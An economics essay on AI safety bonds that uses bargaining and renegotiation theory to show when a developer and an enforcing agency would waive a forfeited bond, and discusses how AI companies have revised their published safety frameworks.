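# Renegotiation-proofness and the waiver of AI safety bonds

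## Safety bonds and the power to waive them

A safety bond is money or another asset that an AI developer pledges and loses if it breaks a safety commitment. Bonds have long been used in other industries. Builders post them to guarantee that they will finish a road, and mine operators post them to guarantee that they will restore the land after mining. Boyd (2001) had already asked, in the subtitle of *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, whether bonding rules were "fulfilling their promise".

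A bond deters because the developer expects to lose the money after a breach, but the bond may not be enforced. Taking the money does not undo the breach, the developer badly wants to keep it, and whoever has the right to enforce the bond may have reasons of its own to let the matter drop. If both would gain from cancelling the loss, they probably will, and a developer that expects this has less to fear from the start. Economists call a contract renegotiation-proof when no later change would benefit all its parties, and an ordinary safety bond may well not meet that definition.

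### Who does what

In a hypothetical case, a developer has nearly finished a new model and promises to complete a fixed set of safety tests before releasing it. Some of the tests check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and others check whether it can break into computer networks. The developer backs the promise with a $500 million bond and owes the whole sum if it releases the model with any test unfinished.

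The developer makes the commitment and supplies the money. It owes the commitment to the obligee, which in this example is a government agency. Only the obligee may enforce or waive forfeiture, the loss of the bonded sum after a breach. A bank acts as custodian and holds the $500 million, so nobody has to collect it from the developer later. If the money is forfeited, it goes to the recipient, a public fund for safety research.

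One body could fill several of these roles. The agency, for example, might hold the money in its own account and keep it after a breach. But the roles carry different powers and interests, which are easy to lose track of when one word such as "regulator" covers them all. The bank pays out or returns the money as the agency instructs. The research fund may want the $500 million very much but have no right to insist on it. The agency has that right, but in this version of the example it receives nothing for using it.

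### Three ways out

Say the tests will take until September and a rival has just announced a launch in June.

The developer could ask the agency in May to drop the two slowest tests from the list. If the agency agrees, they sign a new contract, the developer completes the shorter list, and the model comes out in June. This is renegotiation, which means replacing a contract's terms with new ones that every party accepts. Neither side has breached the contract, so the developer does not forfeit the bond.

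The developer might instead release in June with two tests unfinished, and the $500 million would then be due. If the agency decides not to collect it, that is a waiver. The commitment is unchanged and the developer has still breached it, but the developer does not pay the penalty.

The agency might also settle. It could take $50 million, tell the bank to return the other $450 million, and get the developer to promise to finish the tests by September. This settlement waives most of the penalty in return for the promise. It is also a renegotiation, since both sides accept new terms, but it happens after the breach.

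In June, the developer considers the effective penalty, which is the amount it expects to lose after any bargaining, rather than the sum in the bond. If it thinks a full waiver and a $50 million settlement are equally likely, its effective penalty is $25 million. If beating the rival to market is worth $200 million, it releases the model, although a certain loss of $500 million would have stopped it.

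The three acts also differ in what an outsider can see. A waiver or a settlement still leaves a breach, and a journalist or legislator can ask why the agency let it go, whereas a rewrite in May leaves only a newer version of a document. A rule against waiving penalties would not cover the rewrite, because no penalty was ever due. Of the three acts, rewriting is the one for which AI developers already have a long public record.

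### Promises without a bond

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that pauses while the others carry on may lose years of work and its place at the front without making the world any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose going beyond voluntary disclosure with a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop a training run or a release. A bond is milder because it leaves the developer free to go ahead but makes doing so expensive. It doesn't restrain rivals unless they post bonds too, but it would give the developer some financial reason to keep a promise it could otherwise drop at no cost.

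Developers have made many such promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published safety framework, a document that says which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Few of the frameworks contain a commitment that a penalty could be attached to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve on whether they commit to halting development when safeguards fall short. The best four reached 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. It would be hard to prove that xAI had breached its statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable".

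The frameworks also change. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes Anthropic dropping a safety guarantee for new releases and pointing to its competitors. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to company policies, writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that AI companies' commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model.

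*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), published in September 2026, made the first systematic count, using the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from the seven companies that had issued more than one, tracing 710 commitments, including those that first appeared in a newer version. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a bad result.

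More than half of the older commitments changed materially. Of those 306 changes, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. That percentage can overstate the retreat because it excludes 173 commitments in the newer versions that had no predecessor. If these additions also count as changes, the loosened share falls to just under half.

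Zhu then examined how much of this a reader would learn from the company's own account of a revision. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. For 252 (64%), the account omitted what had changed or in which direction, including 118 (30%) for which it did not mention the kind of commitment at all. The accounts omitted the change or its direction for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Anthropic looks somewhat better than these numbers suggest, because they exclude five revisions for which it published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

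One of the changes could make a bond harder to enforce. Google DeepMind had set a danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version said "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though the announcement reported that capability levels had been "sharpened". An outsider can at least try to check a doubling against a stated period. Without the number, the company and the obligee might both know that AI had crossed the threshold and still be unable to prove it in court. Economists would call such a fact observable to the parties but not verifiable by a judge, and a bond can be forfeited only on verifiable facts.

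Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass of coding, and no human besides Zhu coded the changes independently. Language models also did the reliability checks. On whether a company had announced a change, two of them agreed with Zhu's codes at only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was fully or partly announced. Agreement was better on the direction of change. For the fifty commitments in that check, the two models put the share of weakening changes at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in Zhu's codes. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes that went unannounced. Zhu compared the companies' texts rather than their conduct, so none of the 230 changes is in itself a broken promise, and a company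 may have had good reasons for some of them.

Still, the developers made these revisions on their own authority. California law and the EU's code of practice now require them to explain a revision, but not to get permission for it. In the $500 million example, the developer cannot cut a test from the list unless the agency agrees, and if it skips the test anyway, it owes the money. The bond gives the obligee a share of a power that the developer used to hold alone. How much this improves safety depends on how readily the obligee agrees to changes.

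### The nearest proposals

No AI developer appears to have posted a bond that it would forfeit for breaking a safety commitment, and nobody seems to have published a worked-out design for one. Several proposals come close, and two of them have "bond" in their names.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an article for AI Frontiers, proposes AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on those insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to cover the damage, and the investors bear the loss. To reward caution, Reti and Weil would tie the coupon to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. They estimate a coupon of 10–14% of the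 invested sum, so five laboratories each paying about $10 million a year could support a total of $350–500 million of cover.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) applies the same instrument to the misbehaviour of present-day systems. Each developer writes its own definition of the bad outcome, auditors rate the developer's risk management, and investors demand a higher return if they distrust either. In the accompanying model, a system's impact is random, and investors lose their whole principal if it falls below a threshold set in the bond. They demand a lower return as the expected impact improves. They also demand less as the system becomes more predictable, provided the expected impact is above the threshold, as it normally is.

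Both designs pay out on harm, whereas a safety bond is forfeited on breach. Under either design, a developer that skips its tests triggers no payout unless harm follows, and harm triggers a payout even if the developer completed every test. Under a catastrophe bond, the investors lose the principal, and the developer bears the consequences of its own carelessness only through the price of cover. If that price doubled, a laboratory would pay another $10 million a year by Reti and Weil's estimate, far less than a $500 million forfeiture.

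The most important difference for waiver is that a developer would ask for its safety bond to be waived but wants its catastrophe bond to pay. The catastrophe bond's money covers damage for which the developer might otherwise be liable. The bond's investors would prefer a quiet cancellation.

Some less developed ideas put the loss on the party whose behaviour is in question. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a company that runs AI agents posts a bond, and the trigger is again harm: the scheme destroys the money if an authorised agent causes verified harm. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) does include a deposit that is forfeited for violating a contract, but the AI agents themselves make the deposit, in computing time, and the paper leaves the detailed design for later work.

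The closest match to an AI safety bond is a form of escrow for states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to overrun them. One option is for an independent third party to hold assets that the country would forfeit if it broke its word. The assets might be AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, which the United States could use remotely and the host could seize or destroy.

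The proposal has three difficulties. The first is when to return the assets, which is hardly a problem in the example because a set of tests has an end. The second is how large the assets must be, because a sum that looks large today may mean little to a party that has powerful AI. The problem of size also applies to companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, about a thousand times the bond in the example.

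The third difficulty is that a state strong enough to break the commitment may be strong enough to take its assets back by force. A developer does not need force because it can ask the obligee to waive the bond.

Suppose that by June the model has been released, two tests are unfinished, and the $500 million is in the bank. Who can cancel the penalty, and what would they want on the day it falls due?

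## Why both sides can gain from waiving a penalty after a breach

Only the agency can cancel the penalty, and it has little reason to enforce it. The agency would receive none of the $500 million, and collecting it may take months of litigation. The developer would willingly pay $200 million to get the $500 million back.

Now suppose the agency keeps forfeited money. It will not give up $500 million for less than $500 million, and the developer will not pay more than that to get it back, so no deal would leave both better off. The common claim that both sides gain by waiving a penalty is therefore true only under certain conditions, which depend on who gets the money and what enforcement costs. A small bargaining model makes these conditions exact.

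### The bargain in June

The model is an illustration made for the $500 million example. It applies standard bargaining theory and does not come from a published study of bonds. It needs five quantities:

- F is the bonded sum.
- a is the share of that sum that the obligee receives, from 0 to 1.
- D is any further loss to the developer if forfeiture goes ahead, for example because lenders take fright.
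- E is the obligee's net cost of enforcing: lawyers, staff time and political trouble, minus anything it gains from having enforced, apart from its share of the bond.
- t is the obligee's share of whatever the two gain by settling.

If forfeiture goes ahead, the developer loses F + D and the obligee ends up with aF − E. If they settle, the developer pays the obligee some amount s and both avoid the rest. The developer will pay anything up to F + D, and the obligee will take anything above aF − E. The distance between those limits is the joint gain from waiver:

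S = (F + D) − (aF − E) = (1 − a)F + D + E

The obligee's share of the bond, aF, cancels out because the obligee loses what the developer saves. The remaining joint gain from a waiver is the money that would otherwise go to third parties, plus the damage and expense of the forfeiture itself.

A positive S means that both sides would be better off with some settlement than with forfeiture, but many prices would achieve this. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the standard way to pick one. It considers two rational people, equally skilled at bargaining, who know each other's preferences and have a known fallback if they fail to agree. The bargain should leave no alternative that both would prefer. It should treat two people in identical positions the same way. And removing options the pair would not have chosen should not change their choice. Only one outcome meets all three requirements,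 the one that maximises the product of the two gains. When one side can pay the other, this means an even split, because if one gains x and the other S − x, the product x(S − x) is largest when x is half of S.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) also arrives at Nash's solution, using a model in which two parties take turns making offers. Impatience, or the risk that talks collapse, pushes them to agree. As that pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's, provided the modeller has chosen the right fallback. In the bond model the fallback is forfeiture, which is right only if the obligee would enforce the bond when talks fail.

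The split need not be even. In Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, a player who is more afraid of risk gets a smaller share, so a developer that could not survive losing its bond might have to give up more than half of the gain. Whatever t is, the obligee gets its fallback plus its share:

s = aF − E + tS

This is the effective penalty whenever the two sides settle. If S is zero or negative, no settlement leaves both sides better off than forfeiture, and the developer loses F + D. A developer that would gain b from a breach will keep its commitment only if its expected loss is at least b.

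The closest published match is Polinsky and Shavell's *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (2001), which covers corrupt enforcers such as police officers and building inspectors. An enforcer who catches an offender can report the offence or take a bribe. With no reward for reporting, the bribe equals the enforcer's bargaining share times the fine, so under an even split a $10,000 fine becomes a $5,000 bribe. If the state pays a reward for each report, the bribe becomes the reward plus the enforcer's share of the difference between the fine and the reward. This is the formula for s with aF as the reward and D and E set to zero. A settlement with an agency may be lawful, unlike a bribe, but the offender saves money in the same way.

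### Four versions of the same bond

In this example, the bond is still $500 million and the two sides split any gain evenly, but the early release is now worth $300 million to the developer.

If the agency keeps the whole bond and forfeiture causes no other loss to anyone, S is zero, so the two sides have nothing to bargain over. The penalty stays at $500 million, and the developer waits until September.

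If the money goes to the research fund instead, S rises to the full $500 million. The agency receives half of that as the price of a waiver, so the effective penalty is $250 million. The developer can skip the tests, pay the agency, and still gain $50 million overall.

Suppose the agency would keep the forfeited bond, but enforcement is costly. Forfeiture would cost the developer a further $100 million in lost business and the agency $50 million in legal expenses, so settling would save them $150 million in total. If they split that gain equally, the agency receives the $450 million it would have netted from forfeiture plus $75 million, and the developer pays $525 million. The developer pays more than the $500 million bond because settling also spares it the lost business. Forfeiture would have cost it $600 million, so settling saves it $75 million, but it still pays far more than the $300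 million it gains from the breach. The bond therefore still deters the breach, even though someone counting waivers would record it as a failure.

Finally, suppose the fund receives the money, enforcement costs the agency $20 million, and the law forbids the agency to accept payment for a waiver. The joint gain from a waiver is $520 million, but the agency can get only the $20 million it saves by not enforcing. It therefore waives for free, and the effective penalty is zero.

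| Who receives the money | D | E | Joint gain | Effective penalty | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (a = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | Finishes the tests |
| Research fund (a = 0) | 0 | 0 | 500 | 250 | Releases early |
| Agency (a = 1) | 100 | 50 | 150 | 525 | Finishes the tests |
| Research fund (a = 0), no payment allowed | 0 | 20 | 520 | 0 | Releases early |

*All amounts in millions of dollars.*

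### A larger bond or a larger share

There are two ways to fix the version in which the fund gets everything and the agency can sell a waiver. One is to give the agency part of the money. With D and E at zero and an even split of the gains from a waiver, the effective penalty is $250 million × (1 + a), which reaches $300 million when the agency's share, a, is 20%. The agency would then get $100 million if it granted no waiver, so the price of a waiver is that $100 million plus half of the remaining $400 million.

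The other remedy is a bigger bond. If the agency receives none of it, each extra dollar in the bond adds only 50 cents to the effective penalty, so the bond has to rise to $600 million to deter a breach worth $300 million. Polinsky and Shavell note the same remedy for bribery, since doubling the fine also doubles the bribe. The remedy is unavailable when the fine already equals everything the offender owns, as it does in their main model. A $600 million bond is unlikely to exceed what an AI developer owns, but the developer has to deposit another $100 million with the bank even if it never breaks a promise.

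Neither the 50 cents nor the 20% applies if the agency can't take payment. If it also gets no share of the forfeited bond, enforcing only loses it $20 million, so it waives the penalty, and it would do the same if the bond were $5 billion instead of $500 million. With a share above 4% of the $500 million, the agency receives more than the $20 million it spends, so it enforces, and the developer can't pay it to stop. The effective penalty rises from zero to the full $500 million. A ban on payment is therefore the worst rule if the agency gets nothing from forfeiture, but a very good one if it gets even this small share.

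That assumes the ban covers payment in kind. A safety agency would value a promise to finish the tests by September, or help with its other work. If the developer can offer these, the two sides are bargaining again, and the agency's 4% share no longer protects the whole penalty.

The $250 million figure also depends on the generous assumption that, if talks fail, the agency will go through with a forfeiture from which it gets nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, unrewarded enforcers likewise report offenders who don't pay. If the $20 million cost of enforcement is added to the version in which the agency may sell a waiver, the formula gives a penalty of $240 million. But an agency that loses $20 million by enforcing has no financial reason to carry out its threat, and a developer that realises this can refuse to pay anything. The formula is therefore safe to use only where the obligee's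 share at least covers its enforcement costs, or where something else, such as a reputation for firmness, would make it enforce.

### Paying the party that can waive

In the United States, the party that enforces a penalty does not always keep all of it. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the harm done to the plaintiff, and some states take part of the award. The plaintiff is then like an obligee whose a is below 1. In the model of such laws in *Found Money?* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2003), the two sides settle for less and go to trial less often, "as both parties act to cut out the state". The two sides can even settle after the verdict, when the award is already due. *Uncle Sam and the Partitioning Punitive Problem*, a law article, argues that this makes the statutes easy to circumvent.

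The state treasury is not the only one to lose. *Split-Award Tort Reform, Firm's Level of Care, and Litigation Outcomes* (Landeo and Nikitin, 2006) models how much care a firm takes before any accident. When the plaintiff's share of the award falls, the firm takes less care and accidents become more likely. This result is theoretical, but the mechanism is the same as in the bond example. There, sending forfeited money to safety research halves the penalty, even though it sounds like the public-spirited choice.

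But a share in the money gives the obligee no reason to refuse a change made before the breach. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with a house sale. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. The bet is meant to force the seller down to that price. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party should accept, because otherwise the house sells for $16,000 and the buyer never owes the $5,000.

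An agency that keeps the whole bond is in the same position in May. If the bond works, the developer finishes its tests and the agency doesn't receive the $500 million. An agency that cared only about money would therefore gain by selling permission to skip the tests. Early release is worth $300 million, and splitting that gain evenly would give the agency $150 million, much less than the developer would have had to pay in June. To turn the offer down, the agency has to value the finished tests at $300 million or more. Letting the agency keep the bond can stop it from selling a waiver cheaply after a breach, but it will refuse to sell a rewrite before one only if it values the tests themselves.

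Giving the money to the obligee can also encourage false accusations, because an agency that collects $500 million when a developer breaks its promise has a reason to allege a breach even when there was none. Polinsky and Shavell find that rewarding enforcers discourages bribery but encourages them to frame innocent people, or to demand payment for not doing so. This is unfair to the innocent, and it also weakens deterrence, which depends on the difference between what an offender and an innocent person expect to lose. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people $200, committing the offence adds only $800 to what a person expects to pay.

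The bond in the example can still deter a breach despite some false claims. If false claims cost a compliant developer $50 million on average, skipping the tests costs it an extra $450 million instead of $500 million, which is still enough to deter it. False claims would have to cost $200 million on average before the breach paid. Developers would probably refuse to post such a bond long before that point unless the law required it.

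Polinsky and Shavell found that the best reward for reporting an offence usually leaves some corruption in place. In one of their numerical examples, enforcers bargain well and have fairly frequent opportunities to frame people. The best reward for reporting an offence with a $10,000 fine is then $638. That is too little to make framing worthwhile, but offenders still pay bribes of $7,546 each. In another example, enforcers are weaker bargainers and can frame people less often. The best reward is then $9,600, which ends bribery but lets enforcers extract $9,386 from an innocent person they can credibly threaten.

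An obligee needs verifiable facts to collect the bond, which limits its ability to invent violations. Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2006) conclude that the fight against corrupt enforcement "should be rooted in making information hard", which here means verifiable. It is fairly easy to verify whether a developer ran a listed test before a release date, but not whether its safeguards were "adequate". An obligee with a large stake in the bond could make a great deal of money by claiming that they weren't.

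### Why the developer sees it coming

All of this matters more because the developer can foresee a waiver. It can reason through the agency's position as easily as the agency can, so in May it predicts what the agency will want once the model is out and decides accordingly.

Economists call the problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best beforehand is no longer best when it has to be carried out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built there, and says it will not pay for dams. Once the houses are up, protecting them is worth the expense. People know this, so they build, and the government builds the dams. Similarly, once an invention exists, everyone could use it more cheaply without the patent, but an inventor who expected to lose the patent might not have invented it.

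The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004), in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, stresses that the problem arises even when a government and its citizens want the same things. It doesn't require corruption, bribery or a short-sighted government. The government weighs the whole future correctly, but by the time it decides, people have already acted on what they expected it to do, and it can no longer influence what they did.

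This makes waiver a harder problem than the bribery comparison suggests. Even an agency that takes no payments and cares only about the public may want to waive the penalty. In June it faces a released model and two unfinished tests. Taking $500 million from the developer will not recall the model and may leave less money for finishing the tests. Waiving the penalty in return for a promise to finish them quickly can therefore look like the responsible choice. The bond was meant to influence the developer's decision in May, and collecting the money in June cannot change that decision.

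If the agency announces in advance that it will always enforce, the developer has no reason to believe it unless the agency would lose something by breaking its word. Otherwise, the agency will face the same choice in June as if it had announced nothing. The developer also doesn't need to be sure of a waiver, because Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people can partly predict what the government will do. If the developer puts the chance of a free waiver above 40%, its expected loss on the $500 million bond falls below $300 million, and it releases the model.

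Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments do better with rules that are hard to change than with the freedom to choose the best action each time. A law against building on the flood plain would have solved that problem. A contract is a weaker rule because the people who signed it can usually agree to cancel it, and Hart and Moore's work starts from that fact.

### When the talks fail

In Nash's bargaining model, the two sides always reach a deal if one would benefit both, because each knows exactly what the other wants. Real bargainers lack that knowledge and sometimes fail to agree. A developer may wrongly think the agency is desperate to avoid court, offer too little, and lose the whole bond. Such failures strengthen deterrence because developers can't count on a waiver.

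*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) measured how often this happens in about 265,000 negotiations over used cars, mostly between professional traders. About 35% of the negotiations failed, some because the seller valued the car more than the buyer did. But Larsen estimates that 17–24% of all negotiations failed although a deal would have benefited both sides, or roughly 21–27% of the negotiations where a deal was worth making. Consumers on eBay seem to do worse. In Freyberger and Larsen's *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, 37% of negotiations for the median product end in impasse even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

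To put this into the model, let talks fail with probability k and let forfeiture follow. The developer then expects to lose

(1 − k)s + k(F + D)

If the fund receives the money and forfeiture has no other costs, the expected penalty is $250 million plus k times $250 million, which reaches $300 million when k is 20%. At the failure rates from the used-car market, it would be just over $300 million, barely enough to deter the breach. At eBay's rate, it would be about $343 million.

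These rates are probably too high for a safety bond. A dealer who fails to buy one car can bid on the next, while the developer and the agency can deal only with each other and have months to negotiate over $500 million. A binding settlement also prevents the agency from coming back to demand more. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a bribed inspector can do this, which may deter an offender from paying the bribe at all. If talks failed only one time in ten, the expected penalty would be $275 million and the developer would release early.

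Failed negotiations can keep the penalty in place only if the waiver has to be negotiated. The agency that is barred from accepting payment does not have to agree on a price. It saves $20 million by waiving the penalty, and the developer gets its $500 million back without making an offer.

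## Hart and Moore: contracts that the parties can always tear up

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked how much a contract can still achieve if both parties know from the start that they can replace it. Their example is a sale rather than a penalty, but it shows which terms the parties will later rewrite and which they will leave alone.

### The sale

A buyer and a seller sign a contract for one item, which the seller will deliver later. After signing, each can spend money that pays off only if the deal goes through. The buyer might refit its factory around the item, which raises v, the item's value to the buyer. The seller might buy better tools, which lower c, its cost of production. Both sides then learn v and c, and either trade or don't.

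Both parties can observe the two values and the spending, but a court can't verify them. A court can see whether the item changed hands, but if it didn't, the court can't tell whose fault that was. The contract therefore sets two prices, a trade price that the buyer pays if the item changes hands and a no-trade price that the buyer pays if it doesn't.

The two parties can always rescind their contract and write another, and the court will enforce the new one if both sign it. A clause forbidding changes would not prevent this, because they could cancel that clause along with the rest.

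### What gets rewritten

Suppose that v is 8 and c is 3, so a trade would create a gain of 5, and that the no-trade price is 0.

If the trade price is 5, it stands. The buyer would prefer to pay 4, but the seller knows that the buyer will pay 5 rather than go without the item.

If the trade price is 10, the buyer would lose 2 by trading, so he refuses the item. The seller then signs a reduction to 8, the highest price at which the buyer will accept delivery. If the trade price is 2, the seller would lose by trading, so the buyer signs an increase to 3.

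In the remaining case, the item costs more to make than it is worth, for example when v is 3 and c is 8. No trade takes place, whatever the trade price, and the buyer pays the no-trade price.

These four cases are Proposition 1 of the paper. When the no-trade price isn't zero, the outcome depends on the difference between the two prices, because a buyer who refuses the item still owes the no-trade price. With v at 8 and c at 3 again, a no-trade price of 4 and a trade price of 9 would stand, just as prices of 0 and 5 do.

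The bargaining here is more one-sided than Nash's even split. The buyer can use a price cut only if the seller has signed it, and the seller signs the smallest cut that will get the buyer to trade. When the price falls from 10 to 8, the seller therefore keeps the whole gain of 5.

### The payment that survives

If the no-trade price is 4 and the item isn't worth making, the buyer owes 4 and receives nothing for it. The contract stands even though the payment looks pointless by then. The payment is a pure transfer, so any reduction would leave the seller worse off by the same amount, and there is no change that both would accept.

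The price of 10 was different because it blocked a trade worth 5 to the pair. The parties rewrite a term when it prevents a joint gain, but not when it only moves money from one to the other, even if the payer resents it.

A forfeiture paid to the obligee has the same form as the no-trade price. It matches the version of the bond example in which the agency kept the whole $500 million and waiver produced no joint gain.

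Hart and Moore wrote about investment and trade, so applying their result to safety bonds is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe for the payment itself, since the argument needs only that both sides want the money and that nobody else takes a share. It is less safe as a prediction about public agencies, because a seller always wants more money, while an agency may have other concerns.

The model also fits the rewrite in May, when an agency that values the finished tests at less than $300 million would gain by selling permission to skip them. The bond then blocks a joint gain, as the trade price of 10 does. If the agency values the tests at $100 million, under Hart and Moore's rule it would lower the price of an early release from $500 million to $300 million. An even split of the gain would put the price at $200 million. The developer gains almost nothing by paying $300 million,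 but it still skips the tests.

### Spending too little beforehand

Rewriting a price also changes how much the parties invest before they know v and c. If the trade price is 10 and v is 8, the seller cuts the price to 8. If the buyer had spent 0.6 on its factory to raise v to 9, the seller would have cut the price only to 9. The buyer would have lost its 0.6, even though the investment would have made the pair better off. With a trade price of 5, the buyer would have kept all the extra value, so it would have invested. The seller has the same problem when the buyer raises a low price just enough to cover the seller's cost, because every dollar the seller saves in production lowers the price by a dollar.

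A good contract avoids this by setting a price that will never need rewriting. If both sides are sure that v will be at least 6 and c at most 4, a price of 5 always stands, and each side keeps the full return on its investment. Often v and c vary too much for one price to stand in every case. Hart and Moore conclude in Proposition 4 that the parties then invest too little.

The same thing can happen with spending on safety. Suppose the developer could spend $40 million over the winter on extra testers and computing power, so that all the tests finish by June. If it believes the agency will enforce the bond, the spending is worthwhile because it allows the early release, worth $300 million, without a breach. If it expects to lose only $25 million by releasing with tests unfinished, the preparation saves it $25 million and costs $40 million. It therefore doesn't hire the testers, and the likely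 waiver has reduced safety months before any breach.

The parallel isn't exact. The buyer in the model underinvests because the seller takes the benefit, whereas the developer underinvests because it can escape the loss that its spending would have prevented.

### Half of every dollar

Economists then debated for a decade how tightly renegotiation limits contracts. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, quantified the limit for a case in which only the seller invests. The following figures illustrate their example. An item is worth nothing to the seller, but it is worth 10 to the buyer if the seller has invested 4 in its quality, and 4 otherwise. The investment should go ahead, since it costs 4 and adds 6 to the item's value.

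The obvious contract, which sets a price just under 10, fails to make the seller invest. The buyer is supposed to accept only a good item at that price, but it can refuse a good item too and then negotiate a new price. If they split the gains evenly, the buyer pays 5 for a good item and 2 for a poor one. Investing therefore brings the seller only 3 more, which is too little to justify the investment.

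More elaborate contracts do no better. Suppose the seller says that it invested and the buyer denies it. The court can't tell who is lying, so it has to order the same thing in either case. If it orders a sale at a fixed price, the seller receives the same amount whether or not it invested. If it orders no sale, the two bargain again, and the seller receives 3 more if it invested than if it didn't. Maskin and Moore conclude that with renegotiation the seller can never recover more than "fifty cents of every dollar" of benefit it creates.

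In *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the dispute, Tirole (1999) finds the same limit in research contracts. A laboratory tries to invent something for a customer, and neither can describe the invention in advance. A contract could promise the laboratory any share of the invention's value if renegotiation were impossible, but when the parties can renegotiate, the laboratory gets at most half. This is because the customer can always act as if the work had produced nothing useful and then negotiate a licence.

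Economists call an investment "cooperative" if it benefits the other party more than the one who pays for it. Tirole reports that Che and Hausch proved such investments are hard to protect by contract. Safety testing fits the definition, since the developer pays for it and most of the benefit goes to other people.

But these limits come from facts that the parties can't describe beforehand or prove afterwards. Tirole notes that if the parties can describe the invention in the laboratory's contract and a court can verify it, the possibility of renegotiation doesn't matter, because the contract already leads to an efficient result. This is another reason to tie a bond to a named test and a date. If the bond requires only "adequate" safeguards, the developer can dispute whether it breached the terms and then settle, much as the buyer refuses a good item.

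### Paying an outsider

In their 1988 model, Hart and Moore assume there are only two parties, though they note that a penalty payable to an outsider would help. Maskin and Moore show how, and their scheme works as follows with the figures above.

The seller announces whether it invested. If it says no, it sells the item for 4. If it says yes, the buyer can either pay 10 or challenge the claim. A buyer who challenges pays 6.5 to an outsider, which cancels the sale, and the buyer and seller bargain again.

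- **The seller did invest.** A buyer who accepts pays 10 for an item worth 10 and breaks even. A buyer who challenges pays 6.5 to the outsider and then 5 for the item, and so loses 1.5. It accepts.
- **The seller lied.** A buyer who accepts pays 10 for an item worth 4 and loses 6. A buyer who challenges pays 6.5 and then 2, and loses 4.5. It challenges, and the seller gets 2 when honesty would have brought it 4.

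The seller therefore tells the truth. Investing raises its price from 4 to 10 for a cost of 4, so it invests.

An outside recipient can strengthen a penalty or ruin it, depending on whether the others need its agreement to cancel the payment. Maskin and Moore assume that anyone who would be worse off under a new agreement can insist on the old one. This includes the outsider, who will not give up 6.5 for nothing. The research fund in the bond example has no such right, so sending it the money gave the developer and the agency something to bargain over. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, treat the outsider more like the fund. They expect the two original parties to write a new contract "rather than turn over any money to the third party".

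An outsider who can refuse may still collude with one of the parties, which footnote 20 of the 1988 paper gives as a reason to doubt the idea. Suppose the outsider secretly promises to return 6 of the 6.5 to the buyer. Challenging an honest seller then costs the buyer 0.5 plus the new price of 5 for an item worth 10, so the buyer challenges every time and the seller stops investing.

Baliga and Sjöström (2009) have since proved, in *Contracting with Third Parties*, that fines paid to a third party can produce the best level of investment even if that party is corruptible. The result requires that all three parties together can write any kind of contract that two of them could write behind the other's back. A fund that isn't a party to the bond doesn't meet this condition, nor would one that could promise the developer favours that no official contract would allow.

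Maskin and Tirole avoid the need for an outsider by making the loser pay the other party a random amount. Because both parties dislike risk, they can set the odds so that this gamble is worth nothing to the recipient but still punishes the payer. The draw has to happen instantly, or the parties would replace it with a fixed sum. Maskin and Moore use a similar device and say in a footnote that they disagree with each other about whether it is practical. It seems even less practical for a safety bond, because a public agency would have to gamble with a company it oversees.

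### Can the parties bind themselves?

The more basic objection to the 1988 model is that people who foresee a harmful renegotiation should be able to rule it out. Maskin and Tirole see no obvious reason why rational parties can't make a contract irrevocable, as people already do with some trusts. The usual answer is that a court acts only when somebody sues, so nobody stops two parties who both want to tear up their agreement. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register the contract publicly and carry it out before an arbitrator.

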